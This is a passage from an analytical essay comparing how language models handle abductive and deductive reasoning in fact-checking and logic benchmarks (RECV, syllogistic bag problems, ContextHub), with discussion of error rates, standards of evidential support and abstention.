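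A fairer comparison would weight supported and refuted claims equally. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues don't break down the error rates for each kind of reasoning by verdict, so this balanced rate can only be bounded. In CLIMATE-FEVER, for example, the models made 43 errors on 88 supported and 14 refuted abductive claims. If all 43 errors were on supported claims, the error rate would be 49% on those and 0% on refuted claims, which averages to about 25%. If the models instead got all 14 refuted claims wrong, along with 29 supported ones, the average would be about 67%. The table gives both bounds for every group.

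| Dataset | Supported claims among deductive items | Supported claims among abductive items | Balanced deductive error rate | Balanced abductive error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 58% | 38% | 9–12% | 27–44% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 68% | 86% | 10–21% | 25–67% |
| PHEMEPlus | 72% | 61% | 14–37% | 37–55% |

On VitaminC and CLIMATE-FEVER, the ranges do not overlap, so the mix of verdicts cannot explain the whole gap. On PHEMEPlus, they meet at about 37%. The gap there would vanish only if all the deductive errors were refuted rumours that the models accepted and all the abductive errors were supported rumours that they rejected. A split that extreme is unlikely, but a weaker one is plausible. A model might accept a rumour because a news article repeats most of its details, and reject another because the article leaves something out. After balancing the verdicts, the true gap on PHEMEPlus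 is probably smaller than the raw 25 points.

These bounds assume the counts are exact. Only 46 of the abductive items are refuted claims, so any estimate of how models handle them would be very rough even if the breakdown were available.

### The mix of wording

The similarity filters probably made the abductive and deductive items differ in wording as well as in reasoning, so the models may have been responding to the wording.

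Most of the abductive errors on CLIMATE-FEVER are supported claims that the models rejected. A model that does no reasoning, and answers "supports" when the evidence resembles the claim and "refutes" when it does not, would produce this pattern. It would do fairly well on supported deductive items, where the evidence often says nearly the same thing as the claim, and badly on supported abductive items, which would look like a weakness in abduction. A careful model that refuses to go beyond the evidence would produce the same pattern, so the error rates cannot distinguish between the two.

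The deductive items in all three datasets nominally require the same kind of reasoning, but the error rate on them rises from 10% on VitaminC to 20% on PHEMEPlus, which suggests that features of the text can matter a good deal. VitaminC's evidence is usually a single sentence, while PHEMEPlus has between seven and eight sentences per claim. Length does not fully explain the difference, because CLIMATE-FEVER's evidence is slightly longer than PHEMEPlus's and its deductive error rate is about a third lower. Other differences, such as the style of tweets and the quality of the retrieved news articles, probably also matter.

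Differences between texts can therefore shift the error rate by about 10 points even when the type of reasoning stays the same. The gap between deductive and abductive items is 22 to 29 points in each dataset. To explain all of that gap, differences in wording within a dataset would need more than twice the effect of moving from short Wikipedia sentences to news coverage of rumours. That seems unlikely to me, though the comparison is crude because the datasets differ in more than word overlap.

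There is some direct evidence that wording plays a part. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues read the models' rationales for deductive errors on CLIMATE-FEVER and found that most of the errors involved evidence that was only implicit or that depended on the order of events. The models therefore had trouble with indirect evidence even on items labelled deductive.

Comparing deductive and abductive items with the same degree of word overlap would help separate the effect of wording from that of reasoning type. The annotators, not the filters, chose the final labels, so some low-overlap pairs were probably labeled deductive. Wording would be the better explanation if the models did almost as badly on those pairs as on the abductive items, and reasoning would be if they did much better. The researchers already had the similarity scores, but they report error rates only by dataset and reasoning label.

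### Newer models

No later study seems to have tested the same split on models from 2025 or 2026. The July 2025 version of the paper by Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues covers the same three models. Later studies resemble this test in different ways.

The closest evidence on whether the gap between deductive and abductive claims has narrowed comes from *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., November 2026). It tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on 27 datasets that it treats as tests of abduction. Accuracy averaged about 60% on one of them, CLIMATE-FEVER. But *AbductionBench* used only 50 claims from that dataset and treated the whole dataset as abductive, whereas RECV's annotators labelled 80% of their CLIMATE-FEVER sample deductive. Because there is no deductive group for comparison, the result does not show whether the gap has narrowed.

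Salimi and colleagues' survey compares deduction and abduction using previously published results, so the models vary along with the tests. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. This agrees with RECV, but the test items are short logical arguments, so we can learn little from it about claims with several sentences of real evidence.

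Research on fact-checking gives some reason to expect lower error rates overall. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, was 65% accurate on complex claims that take several steps to verify, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. But newer models designed to reason at length were not always better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. These scores don't separate claims that need deduction from claims that need abduction, so o3's 14-point advantage over GPT-4o could come from either.

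## What counts as a wrong verdict when the evidence is incomplete

In most of the abductive errors on CLIMATE-FEVER, the model called a claim refuted when the reference verdict was "supported." Whether these are mistakes depends on how much support a claim needs to be judged "supported." Fact-checking research uses at least three standards, which can lead to different verdicts on the same evidence.

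### Three standards of support

The strictest standard, strict entailment, requires the evidence to guarantee the claim. No abductive item can meet this standard, so the right verdict on every abductive item in RECV would be "not enough information."

*LLMpedia* (2026) presents a framework for turning a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia. Its fact-checking prompt allows a verdict of "supported" only if the evidence states the claim or the claim follows directly from the evidence. It allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim.

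FEVER's standard of "strong reason to believe" is lower, but its exact level is unclear. In the body of the paper, Thorne and colleagues ask for "strong reason" to call a claim true but "stronger reason" to call it false, which, read literally, demands more for a refutation than for support. The full guidelines in the appendix use "stronger" for both, which reads like an instruction to judge whether the reasons for the claim outweigh the reasons against it. Under either wording, an annotator who is "not certain" must look for additional information, which raises the standard again.

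The lowest standard accepts the most plausible verdict. RECV's prompts in effect apply this standard, because a model must answer "supports" or "refutes" even if neither seems well established.

Textual entailment, an older research task of deciding whether one text follows from another, falls between these standards. The standard definition, repeated in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), is that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader "would infer that H is most likely true". "Most likely true" could mean very probably true or just likelier than not. The definition also assumes ordinary background knowledge, whereas FEVER's guidelines tell annotators to apply common sense but avoid their own knowledge of the world. Common sense and world knowledge are hard to separate. For example, Thorne and colleagues count "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as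 refuting "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", but a reader must know that Hawaiian islands are not in Fiji to reach that verdict.

### Where to put the threshold

The three standards can be compared on one scale, the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. As an invented example, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before the evidence is considered, and the evidence is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 3, giving odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The answer is then "supported" in a forced choice between two verdicts, but "not enough information" if "supported" requires a probability of at least 0.9.

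| How much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Probability of the claim | Forced choice | Threshold of 0.9 | Strict entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.50 | Toss-up | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| 3 times | 0.75 | Supported | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| 20 times | 0.95 | Supported | Supported | Not enough information |
| Impossible if the claim is false | 1 | Supported | Supported | Supported |

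The verdict also depends on the prior. If the claim had a probability of 0.8 beforehand, the same evidence would raise it to 0.92, which passes the 0.9 threshold. So two people who agree on the threshold and the strength of the evidence can still give different verdicts if one found the claim more believable from the start.

The right threshold depends on the costs of two mistakes: giving a wrong verdict and giving no verdict when one was needed. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, W the cost of a wrong verdict and N the cost of no verdict. The expected costs are

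- "supported": (1 − p)W
- "refuted": pW
- "not enough information": N

Suppose p is the probability that a claim is true, W is how bad a wrong verdict is, and N is how bad no verdict is. "Supported" is then better than "not enough information" when (1 − p)W < N, or p > 1 − N/W. "Refuted" is better than abstaining when p < N/W. A threshold of 0.9 is right for someone who thinks a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as no verdict. At a probability of 0.75, "supported" is the better choice if a wrong verdict is less than four times as bad. If no verdict is at least half as bad as a wrong one, abstaining is never better than choosing the more likely verdict.

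When abstaining is not an option and the penalty is E for endorsing a false claim and R for rejecting a true one, the verdict should be "supported" if the claim's probability of being true exceeds E/(E + R). Accuracy penalises both mistakes equally, so its threshold is 0.5. The threshold should be higher for a newspaper if endorsing a false rumour would be much more embarrassing than rejecting a true one.

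### How often people disagree

When human annotators disagree about a claim, they mostly disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had several crowd workers judge each section of a Wikipedia article against a claim based on a real search query. The workers disagreed between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 sections, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on 6,248. About 83% of the disagreements were therefore over whether the section settled the claim.

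One of their claims is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. The evidence lists them as separate varieties, distinguished by the sweet basil in the sweet one. A strict reader would say this refutes the claim, but someone deciding which packet to buy might reasonably consider them the same.

A stricter standard of support can greatly change results. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well language models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. For most models, the quotations at least partly supported the vast majority of claims, but the share of claims with full support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% across models. Common shortfalls included turning "should" into "must" and extending a finding about diabetic patients to all patients.

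Some examples in fact-checking benchmarks are ambiguous or mislabelled. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 such benchmarks. They then selected the 344 cases where a model disagreed with the human label but three automated judges found nothing wrong with its reasoning. Human annotators re-examined these cases and concluded that 159 were ambiguous, 117 had the wrong label and only 68 were mistakes by the model. These proportions don't apply to model errors in general, because the researchers selected cases where the reasoning looked sound. The 276 ambiguous or mislabelled examples make up about 16% of the whole collection.

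In the largest group of ambiguous examples, 38%, the document was incomplete or referred to the relevant facts only indirectly. The same is true of many abductive items. After Seo and colleagues removed the ambiguous examples and corrected the labels, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

### RECV's abductive errors

In the Pluto item, a disagreement over standards can look like a failure of abduction. The reference verdict is "supported", although all the evidence is about Neptune or planets in general. A reader who requires strict entailment would answer "not enough information", as would many who require strong reason to believe. Only a reader who picks the more plausible option would be comfortable with "supported". If a model rejects the claim because none of the evidence concerns Pluto, RECV counts this as an abductive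 error, even though many careful people would assess the evidence the same way.

However, "refutes" is the wrong verdict on Pluto under all three standards, because nothing in the evidence counts against the claim. A model that must choose between "supports" and "refutes" should answer "supports" if it thinks the claim is more likely true than false, even if it would abstain given the option. A disagreement over standards can therefore explain a wrong "refutes" only if the model uses that word to mean "the evidence does not show this".

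Models may well treat missing evidence as refutation. *LLMpedia* reports that, without an explicit rule, a model acting as judge confuses evidence that doesn't mention a claim with evidence that refutes it. Many fact-checking tests also encourage this confusion. Seo and colleagues, for example, used the label "not attributable" both for statements the document contradicted and for those it didn't address. RECV prompts models to judge whether the evidence supports or refutes a claim, but gives no instructions for evidence that does neither.

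One of the two main defenses of RECV is that fact-checkers often have to decide on partial evidence. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues make this point, giving legal reasoning and fact-checking under time pressure as examples, and they are right that a model would be of little use if it never went beyond its evidence. Professional fact-checkers usually reach a verdict. In a sample of 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset based on published fact-checks, 87 were rated "supported" or "refuted". But fact-checkers probably prefer to publish on claims they can settle, and they were free to choose another verdict for the other 13. The need to decide on partial evidence is a good argument against strict entailment, but it does not justify a threshold of 0.5 for every claim.

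The other reply is that Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues took the verdicts from existing datasets. All three datasets had a label for unsettled claims, so whoever called the Pluto claim "supported" could have abstained. This is the stronger reply, because it means that leaving out the unsettled claims did not by itself make any of the remaining verdicts wrong. It is less convincing for PHEMEPlus, which added news articles to rumours from an earlier collection. Its verdicts probably came before the evidence, so a rumour can be true even if the retrieved articles barely support it. If the articles only raise the probability of such rumours to 0.75, even a perfect reasoner will be wrong on a quarter of them.

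Leaving out the unsettled claims also affects which borderline claims remain. Suppose annotators happened to mark 50 of 100 borderline claims "supported" and the other 50 "not enough information". A strict model that abstained on all 100 would agree with the annotators half the time. RECV would keep only the 50 marked "supported", and the model would disagree with the annotators on all of them. The numbers are invented, but the bias exists whenever annotators apply their standard inconsistently.

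Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues justify excluding unverified claims from RECV by saying that these always involve deductive reasoning, because the evidence is either missing or contradictory. This is true if "not enough information" means only that the evidence entails neither the claim nor its denial. But by that definition, every abductive item would belong in the excluded group. If "supported" can mean "probably true", then deciding that evidence is insufficient means judging whether the best explanation is good enough, which is part of abduction. RECV therefore leaves out the cases that test this judgement.

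Disputed verdicts probably explain only part of the gap between the abductive and deductive error rates. In an average setting, the models got about 41% of the abductive items wrong. If 16% of those items were ambiguous or mislabelled, as in the collection that Seo and colleagues checked, and the models were marked wrong on all of them, removing them would lower the abductive error rate to about 30%. About 31% of the abductive items would have to be faulty in this way to bring the rate down to the deductive rate of 14.7%. That is not impossible, since abductive items are probably more ambiguous than average, but it assumes that the models were marked wrong on every faulty item and that the deductive items had no faults.

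### Models that can abstain

If models were just applying a stricter standard than the annotators, they should abstain more often than people when they have the option. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on this. The study had Qwen 3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model, check 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, with "not enough information" as a possible verdict. In one condition, the model searched only small collections of evidence that annotators had selected.

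The final verdict was "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked supported or refuted. The model had all of the annotators' evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which automatic rules for catching poorly grounded answers changed to "not enough information".

Several of the 15 abstentions are easy to defend. In one case, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the model did not treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. A film can be both. FEVER's guidelines apply the same principle to citizenship, as in the Shakira example, and add that a list of someone's jobs may be incomplete, so the model's verdict looks better than the reference. In four other cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site,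 and the model answered that this did not settle whether the event had happened. The annotators' "refuted" seems more sensible in these cases, since an invented story is very unlikely to be true by coincidence.

Pavlíček and colleagues tentatively conclude that the model applied a stricter standard of proof, and that whether this is an error depends on the labeling policy. They used another AI model to sort the abstentions into categories, so the categories are less reliable than the counts.

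The researchers also gave ten models identical evidence for the same claims. Between 8% and 38% of the 215 supported or refuted claims ended as "not enough information", mostly because the models abstained. Larger models did not consistently abstain less. At least seven of the ten models abstained on the same 26 claims, which suggests that something about those claims or their evidence caused the abstentions. However, nobody checked whether the evidence was complete, so some of the abstentions may have been correct.

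When Qwen 3.5 searched a complete copy of Wikipedia instead of the small collections, its correct verdicts on the 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had marked "not enough information" fell from 49 to 14, and nearly all of the errors were "supported" or "refuted". The model had often abstained with the small collections because it found nothing on the subject, but it found related pages in the full copy and gave a verdict. Some of these verdicts may be right, since FEVER's annotators had only a few minutes per claim and found about 72% of the evidence that more thorough annotators did. But a model that consistently applied a stricter standard would not have changed its answers so often just because it found related text.

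Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. Annotators record no evidence for claims they mark "not enough information", so researchers have to supply some to train or test a model on those claims. Thorne and colleagues, for example, used either a random Wikipedia sentence or one from the page closest to the claim. A model can learn to recognize the random sentences because they are off topic, without learning to judge whether relevant evidence is sufficient.

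Qiu and colleagues trained three small language models on examples where a fixed placeholder stood in for missing evidence. All three correctly identified every new placeholder example, but they never answered "not enough information" when relevant evidence was inconclusive. Training on a balanced mixture of examples, which the researchers tested on only one model, raised its detection rate to about 92% on 54 such cases checked by human annotators.

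Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, did better without special training and recognized 96% of those cases. But it overused the label, choosing "not enough information" for 45% of all the test claims when the correct share was 34.5%. It chose "refuted" for only 9% when the correct share was 23%, so its caution led it to miss some refutations that the evidence justified.

A fact-checking system can also lose the ability to abstain because of how it combines scores. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested a system that compared the scores for "supported" and "contradicted" and ignored the score for "neutral". It gave a definite verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence. For one of these claims, 97% of the probability was on "neutral", but the system answered "support" because of how the remaining 3% was split. The study's three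 large language models correctly answered that there was not enough evidence. RECV's forced choice can have a similar effect, since a model that is almost undecided must give the same one-word answer as one that is sure.

How researchers score abstentions also matters. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models gave a verdict on about 90% of political claims and often failed to abstain when the relevant fact-check was missing from their search results. Their accuracy was still high because the test rarely included such cases. The researchers counted evidence as sufficient if the search returned a summary of the matching fact-check, and noted that "no objective ground truth exists for when models should abstain".

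Finer labels would help with some of these cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, recommend a label for partial support. In one of their examples, a small model rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes, although it discussed the rest of the claim. The label would suit claims like this, where the evidence covers only some parts. For the Pluto claim, where the evidence makes the whole claim somewhat more likely, a model would have to report a probability, which researchers could compare with the threshold they think is right.

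## The same rules tested in both directions

RECV's abductive items differ from its deductive ones in wording, subject and mix of verdicts as well as in reasoning. A cleaner comparison keeps the sentences the same and changes only the direction of the inference. Two groups of researchers have done this with short logic problems, and both found that models generally did worse on the abductive ones. But a good part of the difference comes from how the researchers built and scored the problems.

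### Eight patterns

In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, a 2026 preprint, Hirohiko Abe and colleagues started from 27 sets of three terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag". They had presented the work at a conference in September 2024.

Each set yields eight problems, which makes 216 in total. A problem consists of a rule that links the bag with whiteness, an observation that the balls are or are not white, and three answer options: "these balls were in the bag", "these balls were not in the bag" and "neither". The researchers used each problem in two tasks. In the deduction task, the model had to choose the conclusion that follows from the rule and the observation. In the abduction task, it had to choose the hypothesis that explains the observation.

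| Rule | The balls are | What explains this (abduction) | What follows (deduction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the bag was white | white | In the bag | Neither |
| Everything white was in the bag | white | Neither | In the bag |
| Everything in the bag was white | not white | Neither | Not in the bag |
| Everything white was in the bag | not white | Not in the bag | Neither |
| Nothing in the bag was white | white | Neither | Not in the bag |
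| Nothing white was in the bag | white | Neither | Not in the bag |
| Nothing in the bag was white | not white | In the bag | Neither |
| Nothing white was in the bag | not white | In the bag | Neither |

The first row is Peirce's bean example. A hypothesis counts as an explanation if it and the rule together entail the observation, which is the first clause of the formal condition from the opening section. It does not have to be likely. In the last row, the hypothesis that the balls came from a bag with nothing white in it would explain why they are not white, but most things that are not white did not come from that bag.

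In every row, one task has a definite answer and the answer to the other is "neither", so a model that gave the same answer to both would be wrong on at least one.

### The scores

Abe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, first without worked examples (zero-shot) and then with eight (few-shot), one for each pattern. They limited answers to ten tokens, or about seven words, so the models could not write out their reasoning before answering.

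The table gives overall accuracy, then the number of correct answers on the 108 problems with a definite answer and on the 108 where the answer is "neither". The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Abduction | Definite | Neither | Deduction | Definite | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No worked examples* | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 66 | 1 | 33.8% | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 90 | 0 | 72.2% | 108 | 48 |
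| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 68 | 13 | 43.5% | 60 | 34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 79 | 1 | 53.2% | 92 | 23 |
| *Eight worked examples* | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.6% | 62 | 2 | 46.3% | 97 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 28.7% | 59 | 3 | 95.8% | 105 | 102 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7% | 61 | 1 | 49.5% | 107 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.5% | 95 | 68 | 84.7% | 90 | 93 |

Accuracy was lower on abduction than on deduction in all eight comparisons. Always answering "neither" would score 50% on either task, which is higher than every abduction score except that of Llama 3 70B with worked examples.

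Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 66 fewer abduction problems than deduction problems. It found the explanation in 83% of the abduction problems that had a definite answer, and these accounted for only 18 of the 66. The other 48 were "neither" problems. Llama 3 70B with worked examples, the only model that did reasonably well on abduction, found explanations slightly more often (95 of 108) than it drew correct conclusions (90 of 108). It did worse on abduction overall only because of the "neither" problems.

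Worked examples raised GPT-4's deduction score to nearly 96% but lowered its abduction score to 29%, even though every test problem had the same form as one of the examples. The ten-token limit may have contributed, because a model that cannot write out intermediate steps has to match the form in a single step.

### Valid conclusions that count as errors

One worked example in the abduction task has the rule "All things that are waterproof are sold at the shop" and the observation "These shoes are waterproof". The answer is "neither", because being sold at the shop does not make shoes waterproof. But the two sentences do imply that the shoes are sold there, so a model that picks that option gets no credit despite making a valid deduction.

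This happens in all 108 "neither" problems of the abduction task. Abe and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was solving the abduction problems as deductions, so they marked its answers again using the answer key for the deduction task. Agreement rose from 41.7% to 51.9%. This was still about 20 points below GPT-4's score on the deduction task, so they concluded that deduction influenced the model but that the model was not simply confusing the two tasks.

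The overall figure combines two very different results. GPT-4 chose the valid conclusion on 103 of the 108 problems with no explanation among the options, and it chose the explanation on 90 of the 108 that had one. So in 193 of 216 cases (89%), it chose the definite option that followed from the sentences or explained them, whichever was available. It answered "neither" only nine times, always on problems that included an explanation.

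The answer key is defensible because the instructions called for a hypothesis that explains the observation, and specified that the observation should follow from the rule and the hypothesis together. But they also called for the "most reasonable" hypothesis "from a logical perspective", and a model that gives this phrase more weight could naturally choose a statement that must be true. Abe and colleagues also wondered whether the word "hypothesis" was misleading, since another common reasoning task uses it for the conclusion, but replacing it with "reason" made little difference.

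Whichever side one takes, this kind of mistake has no counterpart in fact-checking, where a claim entailed by the evidence is correctly labeled "supported" whether or not it explains anything. The zero on "neither" problems is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 would misjudge RECV's abductive items. The 83% on problems with an explanation is more relevant, but choosing between two opposite statements and "neither" is much simpler than weighing rival explanations. Abe and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that only the correct option works as an explanation at all.

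### Negative words

Abe and colleagues also found that GPT-4 overused the negative option. In abduction problems containing "no" or "not", it chose the negative hypothesis 68% of the time, although this was correct only 17% of the time. They compare this to the atmosphere effect, people's tendency to draw negative conclusions from negative premises.

For GPT-4, valid deduction already accounts for nearly all of this. It chose the negative option on 110 such problems. The negative statement followed from the sentences in 76 of them and was the correct explanation in 25. The other 9 were neither.

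The effect may matter more for the weaker models. A program that answered "not in the bag" if the problem contained a negative word and "in the bag" otherwise would get every definite deduction problem right, as the table of patterns shows. It would get only half of the definite abduction problems right, because it would fail on the last two rows, where two negative sentences have a positive explanation. It would never answer "neither", so its overall scores would be 50% on deduction and 25% on abduction. Llama 3 8B with worked examples scored 49.5% and 28.7%, with nearly the same breakdown by answer type. A gap of about 20 points between the two tasks can therefore appear even if the model does little reasoning in either.

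### Belief bias in both directions

Belief bias means judging an inference by whether its content is believable instead of by its form. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) was an early demonstration that models, like people, do this. It reports only a small effect on easy inferences, where people and models both scored highly. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later work, which found that models given a plausible and an implausible conclusion tend to call the plausible one valid, whether or not it follows from the premises.

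Abe and colleagues measured the bias in both tasks by sorting the problems by whether their rule fits common sense. The rule fits in 66 problems ("All people that had a fun time are smiling"), conflicts in 66 ("All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy"), and is neutral in 84. The next table shows accuracy with believable rules minus accuracy with unbelievable ones, in percentage points.

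| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Average | 11 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Believable rules helped in 14 of the 16 cases and made no difference in the other two. Individual results are noisy, since a 12-point difference is eight problems out of 66, but the average effect is about the same in both tasks. Belief bias therefore does little to explain why abduction scores were lower.

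Believability affects GPT-4's abduction more than the 12-point gap suggests. Each rule appears in one problem with an explanation and one without, so half of the problems in each group are "neither" problems, and GPT-4 got all of these wrong without worked examples. In the other half, it found the explanation in 31 of 33 problems with believable rules (94%), 36 of 42 with neutral rules (86%) and 23 of 33 with unbelievable rules (70%).

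Some of this may be a side effect of negation. If "All people that had a fun time are smiling" is believable, "No people that had a fun time are smiling" is not, so the believable and unbelievable groups may contain different numbers of "no" rules. Abe and colleagues don't break the scores down by both believability and negation. More recent tests use a balanced measure to handle a similar problem. In the test described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the organizers compare plausible with implausible arguments while balancing for validity, and valid with invalid ones while balancing for plausibility.

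Two of the paper's examples are labeled as the wrong type of inference. One starts from the rule that everyone who had a fun time is smiling and infers from some people's smiles that they had a fun time. Abe and colleagues call this a valid deduction, but it is affirming the consequent. The sweet restaurant example appears in a table of abductions, but its hypothesis, that some cakes made there are spicy, is a valid deduction. The answer keys in the printed patterns and prompts are correct, so these errors probably do not affect the scores.

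### ContextHub

*Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu et al., 2025) introduced ContextHub, a larger benchmark that also contains both deductive and abductive problems. Its rules are if-then statements built with "and", "or" and "not". A program generates a tree of these rules, and the difficulty level (1 to 4) depends on the tree's depth. In a deductive problem, the model is given the truth values at the bottom of the tree and must work out the one at the top. In an abductive problem, it is given the value at the top and must work out one at the bottom. The possible answers are true, false and N/A (cannot be determined).

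One of the level 1 rules is

(uplift or erosion) → mountains

The rule is that land will have tall, steep mountains if it has risen or if strong erosion has shaped it. In the deductive direction, the prompt might state that the land has risen but has not eroded. The "or" condition holds, so the land has mountains and the answer is "true".

In the abductive problem that Hua and colleagues print for this rule, the premise is that there are no mountains, and the question is whether there was erosion. The answer is "false", because erosion would have produced mountains. This is really a deductive problem, because the step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P", called modus tollens, is valid.

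The same is true of every item in the abductive half whose definite answer follows from the rules. The level 4 example has a dozen rules about a gymnast called Sophie, who is not considering withdrawing from competitions. Four steps of modus tollens show that the balance beam must be set up properly. In the level 3 example, a company has weak cybersecurity, and the question is whether it keeps its operating systems up to date. Strong security follows from two conditions together, so at least one of them must have failed. The rules don't determine which, so the answer should be N/A.

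A truly abductive question would ask what best explains the presence of mountains. Under the rule, either cause or neither might be responsible, so the strictly correct answer about erosion is N/A. ContextHub therefore tests whether a model can reason backwards through rules, and a model would lose marks for offering a best explanation.

### Scores by level and model

Hua and colleagues wrote 10 deductive and 6 abductive templates at level 1, and 40 of each at every higher level. They made five problems from each template in each of 12 settings: 11 subject areas from Wikipedia and one abstract version with meaningless letter strings. These counts give 15,360 problems, but the published total is 18,240.

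They scored models by F1, averaged over the three possible answers. Guessing would score about 33 if the answers were evenly divided, and the smallest model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, scored roughly that. They reported exact scores only for the deductive half. Each cell below gives the score on abstract problems, then the average over the nine subject areas in their table.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
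|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 / 82 | 99 / 68 | 92 / 54 | 84 / 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 / 80 | 98 / 74 | 91 / 60 | 77 / 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 / 85 | 52 / 70 | 51 / 56 | 45 / 49 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 73 / 62 | 60 / 51 | 44 / 47 | 51 / 54 |

Hua and colleagues say that most models did better on deductive problems across most subject areas, but they show the abductive scores only in charts and don't give an average gap. The 2024 version of *Disentangling Logic* also reports that GPT-4o and the Yi models, a Chinese series, scored higher on abduction than the other models. The gap is in the same direction as in RECV and the bag problems, but its size is unclear.

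On level 4 deductive problems, GPT-4o scored 84 on letter strings but 46 on stories built from the same logical templates. That 38-point drop is larger than RECV's gap of about 26 points in error rate between deductive and abductive items, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. The drop makes wording a more serious rival explanation for RECV's gap than the earlier comparison between datasets suggested.

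Some of the drop probably comes from faulty stories. The language model Claude 3 Opus wrote them, and human reviewers found that at least 96% of a sample at each level followed the template. But a level 3 example in the paper does not follow it. In the template, the performance went smoothly if the orchestra played flawlessly or the tenor forgot his lines, but in the story it did *not* go smoothly. The final answer happens to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B slightly outscored GPT-4o on the story problems at all four levels, despite being far worse on the abstract ones, so something other than logical skill seems to limit scores on the stories.

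The answer key may also be wrong for some abductive problems. At level 1, an abductive problem presumably has one connective ("and", "or" or "not") and a conclusion that is true or false, which gives the six templates. Under the strict, one-way reading of "if", only two of these have a definite answer and the other four are N/A. Hua and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of true, false and N/A answers, and the six templates divide evenly only if "if" means "if and only if". This is weak evidence that the key uses the two-way reading, because the ten deductive templates cannot divide evenly under either reading. If the key does use it, models that read the rules strictly would lose marks for correct answers.

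Hua and colleagues sorted 970 of GPT-4o's errors on the two easiest levels, combining deductive and abductive problems. The largest group, 37%, was "laziness", where the model often answered N/A without using all the information. In another 25%, the model failed to see that "if P then Q" implies "if not Q then not P". Abductive problems depend on this step much more than deductive ones, so this weakness alone could produce a gap between the two.

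In a further 25%, the model let its knowledge of the world override the premises, which is belief bias again. Hua and colleagues' example contains a mistake. The rule is that warming oceans or large greenhouse gas emissions lead to rising temperatures, and the problem says that "global temperatures are not rising" is false. They give the correct answer as no large emissions, but if that statement is false, temperatures are rising, and the rule implies nothing about emissions.

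### Newer models

GPT-4o, from 2024, is among the newest models in either experiment, and current models would almost certainly score higher on the deductive problems. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as Abe's study, tested four open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models were close to perfect on simple inferences where textbook logic and everyday judgment agree, including modus tollens.

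Where the two disagreed, the reasoning models tended to follow textbook logic. For example, classical logic counts any if-then statement with a false condition as true. Since 2 + 2 is not 5, it follows that if the sum were 5, a blue car would be parked outside. Few people would accept that inference, but the reasoning models nearly always did. Instructing them to judge by plausibility and common sense only partly reduced this tendency. This resembles GPT-4's preference for valid conclusions when Abe and colleagues wanted explanations, and suggests that newer models could repeat that error on the "neither" problems. But Ozeki and colleagues did not test abduction, and their models had no ten-token limit.

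In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues gave newer models two sets of rule-based abduction problems, ProofWriter and UniADILR-HGc, but did not pair them with deduction problems on the same rules. No one has yet repeated the matched comparison on models of that generation.

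## Why benchmarks disagree about which is harder

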